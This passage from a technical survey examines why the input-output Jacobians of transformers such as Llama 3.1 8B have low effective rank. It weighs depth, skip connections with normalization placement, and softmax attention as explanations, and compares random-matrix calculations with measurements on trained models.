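(1/(Lm + 1)) × C(Lm + m, m),

where C is the binomial coefficient. It equals 1 for m = 1 and L + 1 for m = 2. Their matrices have complex entries, but *On Words of non-Hermitian Random Matrices* (2019) notes that its own proof technique also works for real ones. That paper shows that the limiting distribution depends only on the number of factors. Multiplying one Gaussian matrix by itself 32 times therefore gives the same spectrum, in the limit of large width, as multiplying 32 independent ones.

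The same moments determine the other measures of rank. For this product, the effective rank is about 437 with unsquared shares and 187 with squared shares, and the stable rank is about 46. Randomly closing half the gates in each layer lowers the rank further. Each layer then adds 2 to the ratio of the mean of x² to the squared mean of x, and the participation ratio falls to n/(2L + 1), or 63.

These results depend little on the entries being Gaussian. Hanin and Jiang allow any independent entries with mean zero, equal variance, a finite fourth moment and a bounded density. They prove that the values s_k^(2/L) spread out almost evenly between 0 and 1 as width and depth both grow, regardless of which grows faster. With L = 32 matrices, the median singular value would be about 2⁻¹⁶, or 1/65,536, even though the average squared singular value is 1.

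The strongest evidence for the depth view comes from an untrained stack with no attention. The participation ratio of its Jacobian falls by 97 percent, and the resulting spectrum has a long tail of small but nonzero singular values, much like the tails in trained models.

### When depth does no harm

Depth separates the singular values only if the individual matrices stretch some directions more than others. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length, and a product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so its singular values all equal 1 at any depth.

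Researchers call the general version of this condition dynamical isometry, meaning that every singular value of the Jacobian from input to output stays close to 1. Everett credits the idea to Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, who studied deep linear networks in 2014, and to Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli, who extended it to nonlinear networks in 2017. To meet this condition, a plain network (one without skip connections) needs orthogonal initial weights and an activation function whose derivative stays near 1 or −1, and it must preserve these properties during training. Such an activation function is nearly linear over the range where the network uses it, which limits what the network can compute. Everett concludes that ordinary plain networks do not meet the condition and lose rank at every layer.

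Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Rank Diminishing in Deep Neural Networks*, make the more general claim that the exact rank of a network's Jacobian can only fall or stay the same as layers are added, since the rank of a product can't exceed the rank of any factor. They acknowledge that this doesn't show the rank must fall. The limit also doesn't apply to effective rank, which can rise, as it did when the two toy blocks that stretched different directions combined into three times the identity.

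Feng and colleagues therefore add two results about infinitely deep networks. If the layers' Jacobians are drawn independently from one distribution and meet a mild condition on their size, all singular values of their product beyond some position become exponentially small relative to the largest. If the distribution is Gaussian, this holds from the second singular value onwards, at the rates given by the closed form above with every gate open.

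Feng and colleagues also measured parts of the Jacobian in image classifiers, including two vision transformers, and found that the number of singular values above a fixed fraction of the largest fell quickly from layer to layer. Some of these networks also pool or downsample their inputs, which Feng and colleagues list as a separate cause of lost rank, so the measurements don't isolate the effect of depth.

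### How far depth accounts for the trained figures

The infinite-depth theorems are of very little use for a model with Llama's dimensions. At width 4,096, the two largest exponents differ by about 0.00012, so after 32 layers the largest singular value is only 0.4 percent larger than the second. Feng and colleagues say the number of significant singular values falls towards 1 at the rate nCᴸ, where C is a constant below 1 that depends on the width. At this width C is about 0.99988, and nCᴸ takes more than 60,000 layers to fall to 2. Distinct exponents therefore don't imply that a few directions dominate a model of realistic depth. The calculation for wide matrices is the relevant one, and it predicts a gradual decline across hundreds of directions.

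A second objection is that transformer blocks aren't generic matrices. Each block's Jacobian is the identity plus a branch, and Everett finds that at initialization the later blocks of the standard design are only small perturbations of the identity. Let r be the size of the branch Jacobian relative to the identity, measuring each by the square root of its sum of squared entries. If the branch is a Gaussian matrix, the calculation for wide matrices gives a participation ratio of

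n/(1 + cL), with c = 1 − 1/(1 + r²)².

At r = 0.1, a stack of 32 blocks keeps a participation ratio of about 2,500, so depth would do little to separate the singular values if the blocks were close to the identity.

The trained blocks of Llama are further from the identity than this objection assumes. Fernando and Guitchounts report that the size of the branch Jacobian, as a fraction of the whole block's Jacobian, falls from 0.963 to 0.518 across the layers. If the branch is uncorrelated with the identity, r falls from about 3.6 to 0.6, and the formula gives participation ratios of about 125 and 260 at those two values. A random stack with branches of this size would therefore still lose most of its rank, though skip connections matter much more in networks with smaller branches.

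The larger problem is that trained models lose far more rank than random products of the same depth. The table compares effective ranks with squared shares, the measure that Fernando and Guitchounts use:

| Model | Width | Blocks | Product of as many Gaussian matrices | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 32 | 187 | 6.7 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4,096 | 32 | 187 | About 42 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 2,560 | 42 | 90 | 5.9 |

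A Gaussian stack of width 4,096 would need on the order of 800 layers to reach Llama's figure. The shapes of the spectra differ too. In the Gaussian product of 32 matrices, the largest singular value accounts for about 2 percent of the sum of squares, whereas an effective rank of 6.7 requires at least 15 percent. The comparison is imperfect because the trained figures probably come from Jacobians averaged over passages, but averaging would have to explain a very large gap.

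Counting blocks arguably understates the depth, because a block's attention and feedforward layers each apply at least two weight matrices in succession. Counting four matrices per block gives 128 factors, and a product of 128 square Gaussian matrices has an effective rank of about 48. That is close to OLMo's 42 but seven times Llama's 6.7. Including the skip connections would raise the prediction further.

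Fernando and Guitchounts ran a control that comes close to testing depth by itself. They split the mean Jacobian of each block into a part that carries its eigenvalues and a remainder, then replaced the remainder with Gaussian noise of the same total size. With the number of blocks unchanged, the effective rank of the full product rose from 7.12 to 215.9 in Llama and from 55.5 to 349.4 in OLMo. The Llama result is near the 187 of a purely Gaussian product, although the match is partly coincidence, since the control keeps the trained eigenvalues and the calculation retains only 512 singular values. The control is still strong evidence that most of the gap between 187 and 6.7 comes from the specific structure of the trained blocks.

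The pattern across layers also fits this view poorly. In a Gaussian product, the first few factors cause most of the drop in participation ratio, and adding a 32nd matrix lowers it only from 128 to 124. Llama's effective rank instead falls most steeply when the early blocks are included, although they are multiplied in last.

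## The view that skip connections and normalization decide how much is lost

The depth argument is strongest for a plain network, where a change in the input must pass through every weight matrix to reach the output. In a transformer, the change can also bypass each branch through the skip connection. Everett argues that skip connections preserve rank, so the residual structure works against a low-rank Jacobian. How much rank a deep network loses then depends on the size of its branches relative to its skip connections, and the placement of normalization controls how that ratio changes with depth.

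### How a skip connection restores rank

Everett studies stacks of feedforward blocks without attention. Each block computes

h + β W_down σ(W_up Norm(h)),

where W_up and W_down are the expanding and shrinking matrices, σ is the activation function, and the number β scales the whole branch. The default activation is ReLU, and the default normalization is RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. The weights start as random Gaussian numbers with variance α² divided by the number of inputs, so α and β both affect the size of the branch. The paper measures effective rank with unsquared shares and gives it as a fraction of the width.

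A branch on its own loses rank because it contains two random matrices with a layer of gates between them. ReLU makes this loss unavoidable. *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry* (Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli, 2017) found that plain ReLU networks cannot reach dynamical isometry.

Everett tracked the Jacobian from the input to each layer in stacks of 48 blocks of width 256, averaging over 12 random seeds. Without skip connections, the rank collapsed. With a skip connection around every block, it declined smoothly. When each skip connection spanned four blocks, the rank fell through the four blocks and jumped back up where the skip connection rejoined the stream.

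Let A be the Jacobian up to the start of a four-block stretch, and B the Jacobian of the four blocks without their skip connection. The Jacobian is BA just before the skip connection rejoins and A + BA just after, so the directions that B had shrunk are available again through A. If B is small, the sum is close to A and the recovery is almost complete, but if B is large, BA dominates the sum and A makes little difference. In the experiment, each skip connection restored nearly all the lost rank at β = 1/√48 but only part of it at β = 1, so at β = 1 each peak in rank was lower than the one before.

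### Short paths and long paths

Multiplying out the Jacobian of two blocks gives

(I + βR₂)(I + βR₁) = I + β(R₁ + R₂) + β²R₂R₁.

The four terms correspond to the four routes a change can take: past both branches, through the first, through the second, or through both. A stack of L blocks has 2ᴸ such paths. Everett groups them by the number of branches they cross, which turns the Jacobian into

S₀ + βS₁ + β²S₂ + … + βᴸS_L,

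where S_k is the sum of all products of k branch Jacobians taken in order. The idea comes from Veit and colleagues, who split the forward pass of residual networks in the same way in 2016.

The path that crosses no branches is the identity, which has full rank. A path that crosses k branches is a product of k branch Jacobians, so it loses rank as a plain network of k blocks would. For ReLU branches with a fourfold expansion, the wide-matrix calculation from the previous section gives such a path a participation ratio of n/(1 + 1.5k), which is 40 percent of the width n for one branch and 6 percent for ten.

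Branch size matters so much because a path is multiplied by β at every branch it crosses. Halving β makes a one-branch path half as large and a ten-branch path about a thousand times smaller.

If β is small enough, only the first two groups matter, and the Jacobian is close to I + β(R₁ + R₂ + … + R_L). Each block then adds its own response to the input, and almost none of it passes through another block's branch. Everett compares such a network to an ensemble of shallow networks whose outputs are added together. Keeping the rank high may therefore have a drawback, since a network that relies on short paths makes less use of its depth. Many leading models keep β = 1 even though smaller values would preserve more rank, and Everett thinks this suggests that large branches have practical benefits.

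The comparison with an ensemble has limits. Each R is the derivative at a stream that earlier blocks have already changed, so layers can build on one another even when the long paths contribute little to the Jacobian. Everett acknowledges that a small gradient can have a large effect on what a network learns, and cites Zhang and colleagues (2024), who found that transformers learned compositional solutions instead of memorizing when their initial weights were unusually small.

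### How normalization changes the ratio

The branch-to-skip ratio is the r of the previous section, the size of the branch Jacobian relative to the identity. If the stream has a root mean square of 1 and the activation is ReLU,

r = b/√2, with b = βαᴹ,

where M is the number of weight matrices in the branch. Each matrix contributes a factor of α, and the √2 appears because ReLU closes half its gates.

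In a Pre-Norm network, the branch receives a vector of standard size, so its output has roughly the same size in every block. At initialization, this output is also nearly perpendicular to the stream. By Pythagoras, the squared length of the stream grows by a constant amount per block, and its mean square after ℓ blocks is 1 + b²ℓ/2. Everett measured a coefficient of 0.51, close to the predicted 1/2.

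As the stream grows, a small change of fixed size becomes a smaller fraction of it, and normalization passes on a correspondingly smaller change to the branch. The ratio at block ℓ is therefore given by

r_ℓ² = (b²/2) / (1 + (ℓ − 1)b²/2).

When b = 1, this simplifies to 1/(ℓ + 1), so the ratio falls as one over the square root of depth, from 0.71 at the first block to 0.14 at the forty-eighth. Later blocks are therefore closer to the identity and reduce the rank less.

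Post-Norm resets the stream to its standard size after every addition, so the ratio stays at 0.71 and every block keeps removing rank. After 384 blocks, the one-branch paths together are 14 times the size of the identity under Post-Norm and 2.4 times under Pre-Norm.

A network with no normalization also has a constant ratio, in this case because doubling the input of a ReLU branch doubles its output, so the branch's derivative doesn't depend on the size of the stream. Everett found that such a network loses rank at the same rate as a Post-Norm network. Output-Norm behaves like Pre-Norm, but its rank is slightly lower because its branches add slightly larger vectors.

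There is a rival explanation for the Post-Norm collapse. The Jacobian of RMSNorm is

(1/rms(h)) (I − ĥĥᵀ),

where ĥ is the unit vector along the stream. The second factor is a projection that removes the stream's own direction. In a Post-Norm network every path passes through this projection at every block, while in a Pre-Norm network the skip connection goes around it. Perhaps the network simply loses one direction after another.

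Everett tested this by treating rms(h) as a constant during differentiation, the same step that produces a detached Jacobian. The network computes the same output, but the normalization's Jacobian becomes a multiple of the identity, so it removes no directions. The rank collapsed just as it had with ordinary RMSNorm. The two versions differed by at most 0.4 percent of full rank across three initialization scales, depths from 48 to 384, and β equal to 1 or 1/√L.

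A second test applied the projections without the rescaling. A product of up to 384 projections, each removing a different random direction, kept at least 98 percent of full effective rank. Even 384 projections don't exhaust the 256 dimensions, because a later projection removes a further dimension only if its direction lies entirely within the subspace the earlier ones have left, and a random direction almost never does. Together, the two tests are strong evidence that the projection isn't responsible for the loss of rank, at least at initialization.

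### The square root of depth

For ReLU branches, the initialization scale α and the branch scale β are interchangeable. Multiplying each of a branch's M matrices by α multiplies its output by αᴹ, so two networks with the same b = βαᴹ and otherwise identical random weights compute the same function and therefore have the same Jacobian.

Depth enters through the number of paths. There are about Lᵏ/k! ways to choose k branches out of L when k is much smaller than L. At initialization, different paths are nearly uncorrelated, so their squared sizes add. In a Post-Norm network, leaving out the constant factor from ReLU, the combined size of all the paths that cross k branches is about

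(b√L)ᵏ / √(k!).

Each extra branch brings one factor of b and one factor of √L. The branch scale, initialization scale and depth therefore affect the result only through the single quantity

βαᴹ√L.

In a Pre-Norm network the ratios differ from block to block, but the sum of their squares is close to ln(1 + b²L/2), which again depends only on b√L.

Everett checked this by finding, at each depth, the value of b that gives a chosen effective rank. That value should fall as L^−0.5 if the argument is right, or as L^−1 if the paths lined up and reinforced each other. The fitted exponents were clearly closer to −0.5, ranging from −0.49 to −0.52 for Post-Norm and from −0.46 to −0.57 for Pre-Norm across three rank levels and two branch widths.

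The derivation is heuristic, as Everett acknowledges. The sizes of the path groups don't determine the rank without an assumption about their spectra and how they align. Everett also measures the curve relating rank to b√L instead of deriving it. The same variable leads to very different curves for the two normalization placements. If the branches are independent, the total squared size of the Jacobian relative to the identity path is the product of the factors 1 + r_ℓ². For Pre-Norm, this product is exactly 1 + b²L/2. For Post-Norm, before the overall rescaling, it is (1 + b²/2)ᴸ, which grows exponentially with depth.

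### A worked case with 48 blocks

Take 48 feedforward blocks of width 256 with ReLU, a fourfold expansion and α = 1. The formulas above give the branch-to-skip ratios, and the wide-matrix calculation then gives an approximate participation ratio,

256 / (1 + Σ c_ℓ), with c_ℓ = (2r_ℓ² + 1.5r_ℓ⁴)/(1 + r_ℓ²)².

| Design | Ratio, first to last block | Identity path's share of squared size | Average branches crossed | Participation ratio |
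|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-Norm, β = 1 | 0.71 to 0.14 | 4% | 3.0 | 38 |
| Post-Norm, β = 1 | 0.71 throughout | About 1 in 280 million | 16 | 8 |
| Pre-Norm, β = 1/√48 | 0.10 to 0.08 | 67% | 0.4 | 142 |
| Post-Norm, β = 1/√48 | 0.10 throughout | 61% | 0.5 | 129 |

The averages in the fourth column weight each path by its squared size. They agree with Everett's direct measurement of the path groups in this Pre-Norm design, where the largest group crosses three branches at β = 1 and none at β = 1/√48. The effective ranks in that paper are higher than these participation ratios, as they must be for the same spectrum.

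With β = 1/√48, the placement of normalization hardly matters because the stream barely grows. Scaling β as 1/√L also keeps b√L constant, so adding blocks no longer lowers the rank. With β = 1, placement matters a lot, and the difference grows with depth. At 384 blocks, the same calculation gives a participation ratio of about 24 for Pre-Norm and about 1 for Post-Norm. Everett describes an approximate plateau under Pre-Norm, but these results suggest a very slow decline, at least by this measure.

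Tarnowski, Warchoł and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamical Isometry is Achieved in Residual Networks in a Universal Way*, had already derived the full spectrum for small branches. They considered residual networks whose weight variance shrinks in proportion to 1/L, and showed that for very wide, deep networks the spectrum depends on one number, c, the sum of the squared branch-to-skip ratios. The choice of activation function matters only through c. The smallest and largest squared singular values are

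(1 + c ± √(c(2 + c))) e^(±√(c(2 + c))),

with the minus signs for the smallest and the plus signs for the largest. For the Pre-Norm stack with β = 1/√48, c is 0.41 and the singular values run from 0.39 to 2.54. The most stretched direction grows only 6.5 times as much as the least stretched one. In their simulations at width 500, the formula was already accurate with 10 layers.

This supports Everett's account for small branches but doesn't extend directly to β = 1. In *Spectrum concentration in deep residual learning*, Ling and Qiu (2018) point out that the derivation is tractable only because it assumes the 1/L scaling from the start.

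### What the feedforward branch contributes

The rank of the branch also matters because part of every change passes through it. The branch's Jacobian is W_down D W_up, where D is the diagonal matrix of gates. If the expanded width is m, ReLU leaves about m/2 rows of W_up active. For the branch to have full rank, those rows must span all n dimensions of the stream, so m must be at least about 2n.

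At exactly twofold expansion, the active part of W_up has full rank, but its smallest singular value is close to zero. The Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the spectra of large random rectangular matrices, gives a ratio of largest to smallest singular value of 5.8 at the fourfold expansion typical of transformers and 3.0 at eightfold. Everett's simulated spectra match the law.

The complete branch benefits less from widening, because W_down still acts on the surviving n dimensions like a square Gaussian matrix. The smallest eigenvalue of the squared branch Jacobian stayed near 10⁻⁶ however wide the branch was. The effective rank rose with the expansion, though, reaching about 80 percent of the width at the largest expansions in the theoretical curve.

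The gain for the whole network depends on how much goes through the branches. In the worked case at β = 1, replacing a constant-width branch with one that expands fourfold raises the participation ratio from about 35 to 38 under Pre-Norm, and from about 7 to 8 under Post-Norm. Everett found that wider branches raise the rank at every depth without changing the square-root law.

Having two matrices in the branch also keeps the representations of different inputs distinct. With a single matrix, ReLU adds a positive mean to every coordinate in every block. These means all point in a similar direction, so they accumulate until the stream is nearly the same for every input. A second random matrix prevents this by turning each block's mean in a different direction. This effect is separate from Jacobian rank, and it is unclear how much the accumulation harms networks in practice. Everett trained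 networks with RMSNorm at the branch input to classify CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. Single-matrix and two-matrix designs reached similar accuracy at depths up to 1,000, although the single-matrix representations had an effective rank of about 2 at initialization.

### Rank at initialization and trainability

Everett also used CIFAR-10 to test whether a network's initial Jacobian rank predicts whether it will train. The networks had β = 1, initialization scales from 0.5 to 4, and depths from 12 to 384 blocks. For each combination, the paper reports the best test accuracy over a range of learning rates.

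Under Pre-Norm, the effective rank stayed above 20 percent of the width and every network trained. Under Post-Norm, deep networks with large initial weights started with an effective rank of 1 or 2 percent of the width, and their accuracy fell towards the 10 percent expected from guessing. At α = 1, the highest learning rate at which a Post-Norm network still trained fell about thirtyfold between 12 and 96 blocks, before the best accuracy dropped to 18 percent at 192 blocks and to chance at 384.

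The match between the two grids is close, but it doesn't show that low rank caused the failures. Increasing the depth or the weights changes much besides the rank, and CIFAR-10 is easy enough that it tests only whether a network trains at all. Tarnowski and colleagues adjusted the initial weights of networks with different activation functions until their Jacobian spectra matched. Most of the networks then trained at similar speeds, but those with sigmoid activations were much slower. The initial spectrum therefore affects training but doesn't fully determine it.

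### How far the ratio explains trained models

Everett's theory covers feedforward blocks at initialization, but not attention or the gated activations that have replaced ReLU in many recent models. The path argument also assumes that the branches of different blocks are uncorrelated, which Everett found to be only approximately true in trained GPT-2 models. Most of the experiments use width 256, but this is probably the least serious limitation, since the fraction of rank that survives doesn't depend on width in the wide-matrix calculation.

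A newer theory of nearly-identity blocks doesn't fill these gaps. In *Geometric and Spectral Alignment for Deep Neural Network I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider blocks whose branches shrink as 1/L and bound how quickly the shape of the spectrum can change from one block to the next. If the singular values of each block follow an exact power law, and some further conditions hold, the exponent changes by order 1/L between neighbouring blocks. This result describes the spectra of single blocks and doesn't determine the rank of their product. They also measure weight matrices rather than Jacobians, and caution that these measurements don't verify the theorem.

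For a model with Llama's dimensions, the branch-to-skip ratio at initialization should cause only a moderate loss of rank. A stack of 32 Pre-Norm feedforward blocks with width 4,096, a fourfold expansion and β = 1 has a participation ratio of about 680, compared with 124 for a plain Gaussian product and an effective rank of 6.7 for trained Llama. Trained Llama's branches are larger than the theory's initial ones, but the random stacks in the previous section had participation ratios above 100 even with branches of that size, so the branch-to-skip ratio alone can't explain trained Llama's low effective rank.

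## The view that softmax attention narrows sensitivity

Everett's theory leaves out attention, which could account for some of the lost rank that the branch-to-skip ratio doesn't explain. Attention is a plausible cause because it passes information through narrow heads, its outputs are weighted averages, and a softmax's output barely changes with its inputs once one token has nearly all the weight. Li and Yao (2026) conclude from a simplified model in *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry* that attention can preserve a few dominant directions while compressing the rest.

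Narrow heads and averaging both limit what attention passes on, but they limit different Jacobians. A softmax that barely responds to changes in its inputs is a weaker explanation for low rank than it looks, and can even raise the rank.

### The Jacobian of one attention head

An attention head multiplies each token's vector x_j by three matrices to get a query q_j = W_Q x_j, a key k_j = W_K x_j and a value v_j = W_V x_j, each of the head's width d. Token i's score for token j is q_i · k_j / √d. The softmax turns token i's scores into attention weights a_i1, a_i2 and so on, and the head's output for token i is the weighted average

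y_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j.

An output matrix W_O then maps y_i back to the width of the stream.

A small change in x_j can reach y_i in two ways. On the value path, the weights stay fixed while v_j changes. On the pattern path, the values stay fixed while the weights change, because x_j determines key j and, if j = i, the query as well. For two different tokens the Jacobian is

∂y_i/∂x_j = a_ij W_V + a_ij (v_j − y_i)(W_Kᵀ q_i)ᵀ / √d.

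The first term is the value path. The second is the pattern path through the key, and it has rank one however wide the head is, because raising token j's score can only pull the output towards v_j. When j = i, the query adds a third term,

C_i W_Q / √d, with C_i = Σ_m a_im (v_m − y_i) k_mᵀ.

C_i is the attention-weighted covariance between the tokens' values and keys. Golden's detached Jacobian keeps the value path and drops the pattern path.

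### When one token takes all the weight

The pattern path depends on the derivative of the softmax. If a is the vector of one token's attention weights, the derivative of a with respect to the scores is

diag(a) − a aᵀ.

If a token divides its attention between two tokens with weights p and 1 − p, the derivative of those weights with respect to the attention scores is p(1 − p) times the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). One eigenvalue is 0, because raising both scores equally leaves the weights unchanged. The other is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and about 0.02 at p = 0.99. When a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, small changes to its queries and keys therefore have almost no effect on the weights.

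With more tokens, the derivative's singular values roughly follow the attention weights. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* proves that the kth largest singular value lies between the kth and (k+1)th largest weights. For weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the singular values are 0.38, 0.16, 0.10 and 0.

This also limits the rank of the pattern path. *Echo* (2026) shows that when a head has T tokens to attend to, its Jacobian with respect to the query has rank at most T − 1, or the width of the keys or values if that is smaller. By the result above, tokens with negligible weight hardly count towards T. So a head that spreads its attention over five tokens can respond to its query in only about four directions, even if it is 128 dimensions wide.

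It might seem to follow that peaked attention produces a low-rank Jacobian, but for a single head the opposite can happen. Consider a head of width 128 whose queries, keys and values have entries of typical size 1. A token gives weight p to itself and 1 − p to one other, unrelated token. Both parts of the pattern path then push the output along the same line, the difference between the two values, so the pattern path has rank one. If the three projection matrices each have perpendicular rows of length 1, and read perpendicular parts of the stream, the same-token Jacobian works out as follows:

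| Weight on itself, p | Softmax eigenvalue, 2p(1 − p) | Gain of the pattern path, one direction | Gain of the value path, 128 directions | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 6.93 | 0.50 | 2.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 2.49 | 0.90 | 91 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.99 | 128 |

When a head's attention is split between two tokens, the direction that shifts attention from one to the other dominates its Jacobian. Once attention saturates on one token, that direction fades and the value path remains, with its flat spectrum. Saturation removes directions that affect only the queries and keys, so the exact rank can fall, but the effective rank can rise a great deal. If softmax narrows a head's sensitivity, it does so mainly while attention is split between a few tokens.

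Some experimental support for this view comes from vision transformers. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* introduces a training penalty that keeps the softmax derivative small, which pushes attention towards patterns that are either more peaked or more uniform. In an image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, the penalty considerably reduced the largest singular value of the Jacobian of nearly the whole model, while lowering accuracy by at most about two percentage points. This suggests that the pattern path contributes to the most sensitive direction. However, the penalty also changes the learned weights, and the paper reports only the largest singular value, so the effect on rank is unknown.

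The paper also argues that gradients for the query and key matrices can fade when attention is nearly uniform, because the largest eigenvalue of the softmax derivative is then 1/N for N tokens. The Jacobian doesn't necessarily shrink too. C_i multiplies the softmax derivative by the values on one side and the keys on the other, so with uniform weights it equals the ordinary covariance between values and keys. This covariance can stay large in a long text if tokens with different keys consistently have different values. The paper's supporting measurements divide each gradient by the cube of the input matrix's norm, which removes growth that could offset the factor of 1/N. Near-uniform attention therefore makes the pattern path's contribution negligible only when the tokens are nearly alike or their keys and values are unrelated.

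Softmax's narrowing of sensitivity cannot explain the effective rank of 6.7 for Llama's full stack, because Fernando and Guitchounts ran each block on a single token, whose attention weight is always 1.

### The width of a head

The output of a head of width 128 can vary in at most 128 directions, so its Jacobian has rank at most 128 on either path. This limit would apply however the attention weights were set, with or without a softmax.

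However, a transformer adds together the outputs of many heads. Cirrincione (2026), in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, notes that the rank of the combined output is the dimension of the space spanned by all the heads' output directions together. In BERT-Base, an older language model, the 12 heads each have width 64, for a total of 768, which is also the width of the residual stream. If the heads' output directions overlap as little as possible, the narrowness of each head does not reduce the rank of the layer's output.

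Trained heads might overlap more than that. Cirrincione shows that specialization generally doesn't change the dimension of each head's output, so any loss of dimension must come from several heads writing in similar directions. Cirrincione conjectures that strongly directional heads, in which token i's score for token j differs greatly from j's score for i, tend to do this, and proposes testing the conjecture by measuring the angles between the heads' output spaces.

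In many recent models, several heads share the same keys and values, which lowers the maximum rank of the value path's Jacobian. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 query heads of width 128 but only 8 key heads and 8 value heads, so its value path reads at most 8 × 128 = 1,024 of the stream's 4,096 directions. The Jacobian's rank can't exceed that number, even though the 32 heads can still write to all 4,096 directions because each has its own part of W_O.

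The pattern path can exceed this limit because the 32 query matrices together can read all 4,096 directions, but in practice it may add few directions. If each head divides its attention among five tokens, the queries contribute about 32 × 4 = 128 directions, and the keys add at most one per head. If every head saturates, these extra directions disappear and the limit is again 1,024.

This is still far above 6.7, and the skip connection makes the ceiling matter less. Let R be the Jacobian of Llama's attention branch with the patterns fixed, so that its rank is at most 1,024. The squared singular values of I + R are the eigenvalues of

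I + R + Rᵀ + RᵀR.

The terms after the I have a combined rank of at most 2,048, so at least 2,048 singular values are exactly 1. A narrow branch therefore guarantees that many of the attention layer's singular values equal 1. The layer can have a low effective rank only if attention strongly amplifies some of the directions it reads, and the width of the heads doesn't determine whether that happens.

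The feedforward layer in the same block also reads the entire stream, and successive attention layers can read different sets of 1,024 directions. A fixed bottleneck would require all these layers to read mostly the same directions.

### Averaging over tokens

Averaging affects a different object, the full-sequence Jacobian. Let P be the matrix of one head's attention weights, with a row for each token that attends and a column for each token it attends to, and let W = W_O W_V. With the pattern fixed, the head's Jacobian for the whole text is the Kronecker product

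P ⊗ W,

which replaces each weight a_ij with the block a_ij W. Its singular values are all the products of a singular value of P and a singular value of W. The effective rank, participation ratio and stable rank therefore multiply too. If P has a stable rank of 2 and W has a stable rank of 50, the stable rank of the whole map is 100.

In the extreme case, every token attends equally to all N tokens. P then has rank one, and the head passes on only the average of the tokens. If one token changes by some amount and another by the opposite amount, the output stays the same.

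A language model can't do exactly this, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. When all scores are equal, token i receives the average of the first i tokens, so different tokens receive different averages. Li and Yao calculate that the squared singular values of P then sum to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, which is about 7.5 for 1,024 tokens, while the largest singular value is between 1 and 2. The stable rank for 1,024 tokens is therefore between 1.9 and 7.5, and it grows roughly as the logarithm of the text length.

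Trained attention matrices also have a few singular values much larger than the rest. In a pretrained transformer with texts of 512 tokens, *Linformer* (2020) found that the largest few held most of the information in the attention matrix, and that they were more dominant in higher layers. For GPT-2 on texts of 1,024 tokens, Li and Yao report that the median head has a stable rank of 1.18, because one singular value dominates, but an effective rank of 314 (using unsquared shares), because a long tail of smaller values follows.

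Attention sinks are one likely reason for the dominant singular value. Language models often attend heavily to a particular token, such as the first, regardless of the text. If every token put all its weight on the first one, P would have a single nonzero singular value, √N. Only changes to the first token would then affect the head's output, and they would affect it at every position.

The theory that Li and Yao propose for these spectra fits the data less well than the measurements might suggest. It replaces the matrix of scores with a diagonal matrix of its singular values, and then applies the softmax. On the diagonal, a score s competes with N − 1 scores of zero, so its attention weight is

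eˢ / (eˢ + N − 1).

Softmax puts nearly all the weight on one token when its score is well above ln N, where N is the number of tokens (ln N is 6.9 for 1,024 tokens). Scores well below ln N give nearly uniform averages. Without a causal mask, k high scores then produce k + 1 singular values near 1, and the rest are near zero. In GPT-2, a score matrix has rank at most 64, so it can have at most 64 high scores.

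For GPT-2, this model predicts a median stable rank of 27.5 and an effective rank of 95, compared with the measured 1.18 and 314. Its stable rank, which depends heavily on the dominant singular value, is too high, and its effective rank, which is more sensitive to the tail, is too low. Li and Yao explain why this can happen. If the scores within each row are equal but the score matrix has one large singular value, the true attention matrix is uniform and has rank one, whereas their model predicts two large singular values. The singular values of the scores don't determine those of the attention matrix, so the measured spectra are much stronger evidence than the theorem.

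Li and Yao also caution that the spectra of single heads don't determine the spectrum of the combined output. Each head contributes a term P ⊗ W, and if different heads attend to different tokens, the sum of these terms can keep differences that any one head would remove. The skip connection then adds the identity, which preserves every difference.

Averaging doesn't lower the rank of the same-token Jacobian, because it changes only the factor a_ii in a head's value path, a_ii W. So although averaging can reduce the number of directions in a text, it doesn't explain why one token's effect on itself should be concentrated in a few directions.

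### Rank collapse of representations

Most research on attention and rank concerns the token vectors themselves. In 2021, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas proved that in an attention network without skip connections or feedforward layers, all tokens converge to the same vector, and their distance from that state shrinks doubly exponentially with depth. A quantity that shrinks doubly exponentially, such as 0.5 raised to the power 2ᴸ after L layers, falls below one in a billion after five layers.

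Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022), in *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, found that skip connections only delay the collapse if the branches keep their full size. They analysed randomly initialized networks with uniform attention, linear activations and no normalization. For N perpendicular tokens of equal length, their formulas reduce to an average correlation between tokens of

(g − 1) / (g − 1 + N), with g = (1 + α²)ᴸ,

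where α is the scale of the attention branch and L is the number of layers. With 1,000 tokens and α = 1, the correlation is 0.06 after 6 layers, 0.80 after 12 and above 0.999 after 20. With α = 1/√L, g never exceeds 2.72, so the correlation stays below 0.002 at any depth.

They also showed that collapse interferes with training because the gradient for the query and key matrices depends on how much the tokens differ. This gradient vanishes when the tokens are all the same, while the gradient for the value matrix does not. Scaling the branches by 1/√L and removing normalization raised the BLEU score of a small German–English translation model trained with plain gradient descent from 31.4 to 32.8. Adding a factor inside the softmax to enlarge the query and key gradients raised it to 35.7, slightly above the 35.4 that the original design achieved with the usual Adam optimizer.

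In *Mind the Gap*, Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner (2024) showed that long texts can also cause collapse, even in a single layer. They assume T perpendicular token vectors of length 1 and random query and key matrices. As T grows, the largest singular value of the attention matrix tends to 1, because each row sums to 1, while the second largest falls as 2σ/√T, where σ depends on the initial size of the query and key weights. The layer's outputs then approach a single shared vector. ReLU and sigmoid attention have a similar gap between these values because their weights also have a nonzero average, so softmax isn't the only cause.

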